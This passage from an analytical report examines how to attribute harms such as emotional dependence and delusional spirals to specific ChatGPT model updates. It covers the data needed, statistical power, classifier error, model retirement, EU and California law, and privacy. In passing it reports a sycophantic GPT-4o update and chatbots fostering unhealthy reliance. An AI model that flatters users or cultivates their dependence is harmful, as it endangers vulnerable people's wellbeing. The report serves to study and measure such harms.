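The log may contain some indirect evidence about this. If ChatGPT did direct Adam to seek help more than 100 times, an analyst could compare what he wrote after those replies with what he wrote after replies that only kept him talking. The two kinds of reply probably came at different moments, and the referrals may have followed his most distressed messages, so the comparison would be confounded. It would still be better evidence of how he responded to caution than either side's totals.

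## The data an attribution study needs, and who holds them

Attributing a harm to an update requires several records besides the chat log, which shows only what one person and a chatbot wrote to each other. Companies have to start keeping most of these other records before anyone suspects a problem.

### Six records

- A dated log of every change. This has to cover system prompts, memory, filters and routing (the rules that decide which model answers) as well as new weights. If the log leaves out a prompt change made in the same week as a new model, the model gets the blame for both.
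- Snapshots that still run. Without them, nobody can test an old version for a behaviour that people began to worry about later. A snapshot should include the system prompt and filters, since the weights alone may behave differently from the product.
- Behaviour scores for every version, from the same test prompts. Without scores, an analyst can't tell which updates made the chatbot clingier, or combine the evidence from versions that behave alike.
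- Each user's version history. Suppose an update raises dependence from 5% to 8%, but a fifth of the people recorded on each version actually used the other. If these errors are unrelated to dependence, the recorded groups will show 5.6% and 7.4%, and the effect shrinks from 3 points to 1.8.
- Outcomes measured before the update and repeatedly after it. With no earlier measurement, an analyst can't tell who was already lonely. With only one later measurement, a harm that peaks at another time can go unnoticed.
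- Follow-up of people who leave. Suppose 60 of 1,000 users become dependent on the old version and 100 of 1,000 on the new one, but half of those 100 then quit in distress. Among the remaining users, the rates are 6% and 5.3%, so the worse version looks safer.

The log has to identify the model version that wrote each reply, because routing can send a conversation to a model the user didn't select. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A record of which model each user selected would therefore be wrong for the conversations that matter most.

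Baselines are also easy to miss, because researchers can't collect them after a system has changed. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before its joint research with MIT, which began months after GPT-4o's launch. No later study can measure how attached those users were before they used GPT-4o.

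Not every method needs all six records.

| Method | Minimum data | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying conversations | both snapshots, stored conversations, a way to score replies | developer, and outsiders while both versions are available |
| Interrupted time series | the update's date, a regular outcome series that starts well before it | outsiders, if posts or reviews will do |
| Distributed-lag model | behaviour scores for many dated versions, a long outcome series | developer |
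| Panel study | at least three surveys of the same people, their version histories | outsiders have surveys, developer has histories |
| Randomised trial | random assignment, two versions or a way to vary the behaviour, outcomes for everyone assigned | either |
| Long holdout | random assignment, an old version kept running, outcomes for the whole lag | developer |
| Comparing users by task | each user's earlier mix of tasks, scores by task, outcomes before and after | developer, if it also runs surveys |
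| One person's case | a full log with versions, evidence about life offline, ideally a risk ratio | family, developer and researchers each have part |

### Counting a rare outcome

Even with every record in place, a study may be far too small, because the outcome it looks for can be rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people.

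Suppose an update raised the share to 0.18%. That would mean 270,000 more people in any one week. To detect the rise by comparing a group on the old version with a group on the new one, each group needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For a two-sided test at the 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference z₂ is 0.84. Putting in the numbers,

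n = 7.85 × (0.001498 + 0.001797) / 0.0003² ≈ 287,000

The test would then compare about 431 cases with 517. The formula squares the difference between the shares, so larger effects take far fewer people to detect. Detecting a doubling to 0.30% would take only about 15,700 people per group.

ChatGPT has enough users for this, since both groups together would be about 0.06% of its weekly users. A trial of several hundred people is far too small. At a rate of 0.15%, the MIT and OpenAI trial of 981 people would contain one or two such users. A trial with 500 people per group could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to roughly 2%, or thirteen times the starting rate.

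Those trials could find smaller effects because they used graded scores, to which every participant contributes. Suppose attachment follows a bell curve and only the top 0.15% counts as heightened. Moving the entire curve up by 0.06 standard deviations would raise that share to about 0.18%, and a trial could detect the shift in the average with about 5,000 people per group. But this works only if the update affects everyone about equally. An update that seriously harms one user in 3,000 and doesn't affect the rest will show up only in the large count.

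### When the classifier changes too

The 0.15% comes from software that looks for signs of attachment in text, not from asking people. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms. The share of users flagged is

flagged = recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

where p is the true share, recall is the proportion of true cases that the classifier catches, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of everyone else that it flags by mistake. In this table, all the numbers are invented except for the starting 0.15%.

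| | True share | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.15% | 80% | 0.100% | 0.220% |
| Real rise, same classifier | 0.18% | 80% | 0.100% | 0.244% |
| No rise, looser classifier | 0.15% | 80% | 0.130% | 0.250% |
| Real rise, stricter classifier | 0.18% | 80% | 0.076% | 0.220% |

In the first row, about 45% of the flags are false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one person in a thousand. These false alarms dilute the real rise in the second row, so detecting it would take about 632,000 people per group instead of 287,000. In the third row, a slightly looser classifier creates a bigger apparent rise than the real one. In the last row, a stricter classifier hides the real rise completely.

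A new model can also change the classifier's accuracy even if the classifier stays the same. OpenAI trained the October 2025 version of GPT-5 to respond to signs of emotional reliance by encouraging contact with other people. If users react by no longer telling the chatbot how much they need it, the classifier's recall and the flagged share will both fall, even if users need the chatbot just as much as before.

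One safeguard is to run the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations from before and after the update. This reveals differences between the classifiers but not changes in how openly people write. To detect those changes, reviewers who don't know which version wrote the replies should check samples from both periods, including conversations that neither classifier flagged. Checking the unflagged conversations is laborious because missed cases are rare. In the first row, only about one unflagged user in 3,300 is a missed case.

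Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Judging the user's state may be no easier. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) finds no unified framework for identifying emotional overreliance in long conversations, which makes overreliance hard to distinguish from harmless frequent use, attachment or intimacy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that, without proper validation, scores computed from text only weakly approximate a person's psychological state. Giving a questionnaire to a random sample of flagged and unflagged users would show how closely the software's flags match their answers.

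OpenAI says that its estimates may change materially and may not be comparable with later ones. It estimated that the update reduced undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%, but it gave only one figure for the number of such users. Its figures are evidence that the replies improved, but they don't show whether fewer people became dependent.

### What developers and outsiders can see

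Developers have the logs, old versions of the system, release dates and records of which users were in each A/B test. They often lack a direct measure of how users are doing, because they can get one only by asking people, including those who have stopped using the system.

Outsiders can survey anyone who agrees to answer, but they mostly have to guess which version the person used. Public posts have dates but no version histories. Donated chats have more detail, but they come from people who had a reason to donate them, so they may not represent users in general. Mills Rodrigo describes the Human Line Project's collection as the largest repository of delusional-spiral chat logs outside the companies, with submissions from 31 countries. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. This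 doesn't mean that therapy-seekers are at low risk, because that depends on their share of all users, which only the companies have the data to determine. Therapy-seekers would be overrepresented among the cases if they made up 1% of users, and underrepresented if they made up 20%.

### After GPT-4o's retirement

Outsiders can at least run their own tests on a model while the developer offers it. On 29 January, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. If OpenAI had removed it for a randomly chosen half of those users a few months earlier, questionnaires could have shown whether losing it made people better or worse off.

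The model remained available longer in the API. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, and OpenAI's updated list of November 2026.

| Version | Shutdown date in the API |
|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 snapshot | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 January 2027 |

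The loss of chatgpt-4o-latest, in the first row, was probably the greatest, because it was the closest match outsiders had to the GPT-4o that people used in the app. The two GPT-4o snapshots still running in November date from 2024, so they include none of OpenAI's 2025 changes and can't reproduce the sycophantic update of April 2025 or the version it replaced. Nicholls and colleagues ran their delusion test on the May 2024 snapshot, and since October other researchers have had no ordinary way to repeat it.

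Researchers can still score old transcripts with better classifiers, but they can't ask the old version new questions or find out how often it would have given the same reply. The repeat rate matters because people tend to keep the worst transcripts, and a rerun can produce much better replies, as Moore and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

Some access to a model may remain after it is shut down. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through its sales team, though an academic group may struggle to pay for it. OpenAI presumably also keeps the old weights, which would let it run tests for a court or regulator.

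The notice periods for model shutdowns are short compared with the time a slow harm takes to appear. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, such as those tuned for chat. It may give only two weeks for preview models. OpenAI gave notice for the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on 8 May 2026 and shut them down on 10 August. A harm that takes six months to appear may first show up after the version that caused it has been shut down.

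According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the API now has a model called chat-latest that points to the latest model available in ChatGPT's paid plans and changes regularly. OpenAI updated it on 24 November 2026, for example. Researchers can run a fixed set of prompts on it every week and store the replies. These records are much better than nothing, but they can't replace a snapshot of the model because they only contain answers to questions that someone thought to ask before the version changed.

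### What the law makes companies share

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to giving outsiders access to the companies' own records. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with extra duties, including assessing and reducing risks to users' physical and mental well-being.

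Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already public on the service, which is little help with private chats. Paragraph 4 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. Such a request could in principle cover release dates, version histories, classifier results and past A/B tests. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

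It isn't clear whether the designation covers the conversations that matter here. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that most people use ChatGPT through the chat interface, which may not search the web at all. They think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission or a court disagrees, the rules may not cover people who confide in ChatGPT every night without using search.

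OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so researchers' requests for data would probably end up with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. According to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers who want personal data must show that they comply with EU data protection law. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request if the company doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* objects that researchers and the regulator can do little to verify such a claim, partly because companies need not list all the data they hold. Article 40 also requires companies to explain the design and testing of their algorithms, but only to regulators, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* shows.

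Even perfect access rules only help researchers obtain data that someone collected. If OpenAI didn't survey its users before an update, for example, researchers have no baseline to request.

Incident reporting under the EU AI Act is less useful for slow harms. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, but general-purpose chatbots usually aren't classed as high-risk. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. That requirement could cover a suicide after months of conversation, but it probably wouldn't cover a million people becoming slightly lonelier, because no single event would prompt a report.

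The timing is also circular for delayed harms, because researchers would need the data to find the causal link that triggers reporting. Under Article 73, the provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Neither article requires the provider to send the regulator comparable information about users who weren't harmed, so the reports alone couldn't be used to estimate a risk.

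California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, along with their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

A yearly count of referrals will be very hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot has more users, or because a new version detects distress better. A company that made its chatbot more careful could report a higher number than one that had done nothing. The law doesn't require a breakdown by version or month. It also bars information that identifies users, so researchers won't be able to connect a referral with what happened to the person afterwards.

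### How drug regulators find delayed harms

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and regulators look for patterns that deserve investigation. Researchers then test these suspicions in records that also include people who had no side effect.

A common first check is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a problem with the share for other drugs. The same check would work for chatbot versions. If 40 of 400 complaints about one version mention dependence, compared with 100 of 5,000 about all the others, the ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or 5, which would be worth investigating. It isn't a risk ratio, because nobody knows how many users had the problem without complaining. A news story about dependence could produce the same figure by prompting people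 to report it.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, shows how the second step works. Doctors in the United States began giving it to infants in 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, and health officials recommended suspending the vaccine. Some infants get intussusception without the vaccine, so the reports alone couldn't show whether the vaccine was causing it. Investigators compared the vaccination records of 429 infants who had the condition with those of 1,763 who didn't, and found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times as high 3 to 14 days after the first dose.

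That harm was unusually easy to attribute. It appeared within two weeks, doctors could diagnose it, and medical records showed both the date of the dose and the illness. Linking depression to a chatbot would require someone to connect two sets of records, because the company knows which version a person used but not whether they later became depressed, and a doctor may know about the depression but not the chatbot. A chatbot's name can also cover a dozen versions, whereas a drug stays chemically the same from month to month. Complaints about chatbots would therefore need the equivalent of a vaccine's batch number, which the app could attach automatically to each report.

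The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel monitoring system is a useful precedent for the second step. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the same analysis program on them, and return summary results. Chatbot companies could do the same with behaviour scores and usage data, but linking these to health records would still require a common identifier and a legal basis for using it.

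### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A leaked conversation could seriously harm the user, and removing their name may not protect them much if the conversation mentions their employer, town and illness. It may also describe a partner or friend who never agreed to be included. These are good reasons to refuse to give researchers copies of raw conversations, even for a worthwhile study.

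Collecting more data to protect people can be unfair to them. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that trying to find harms through deeper personalisation could place extra labour and privacy burdens on marginalised users. The objection also applies to attribution studies, because researchers most want to see the conversations of lonely and distressed people.

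Secure access reduces the risk of leaks. Researchers work inside a controlled computer system, and staff check that they take out only statistical results. Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025) reports that the regulator can require such a system under the EU's rules. But somebody still analyses intimate conversations without the users' consent. It is less intrusive to run classifiers so that no person reads the text, as OpenAI did in its joint research with MIT, but this introduces the classification errors described above.

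Companies could also publish totals, such as the weekly number of users on each version and the number flagged for dependence. These would be enough for a time series or a distributed-lag model, but not for following individuals. Totals can expose people too when the groups are small. If a table shows two dependent 16-year-olds in one small region, a classmate might recognise them. Leaving small groups out of the tables prevents this, but it can also hide vulnerable groups where an update does most of its harm.

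A third option is a panel of users who agree to let researchers combine their questionnaires with their version histories and perhaps their health records. Participants could share the dates, versions and behaviour scores of their conversations without sharing the text. This is the most respectful way to link a version to an outcome. As in the trials, though, the people who agree won't represent all users, and they may confide less because researchers are watching.

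A holdout could require very little disclosure. If the company assigns versions at random and follows everyone up, it can report the main result in four numbers: how many people it assigned to each version and how many in each group became dependent. Readers would have to take those numbers on trust unless an independent auditor could check them against the logs.
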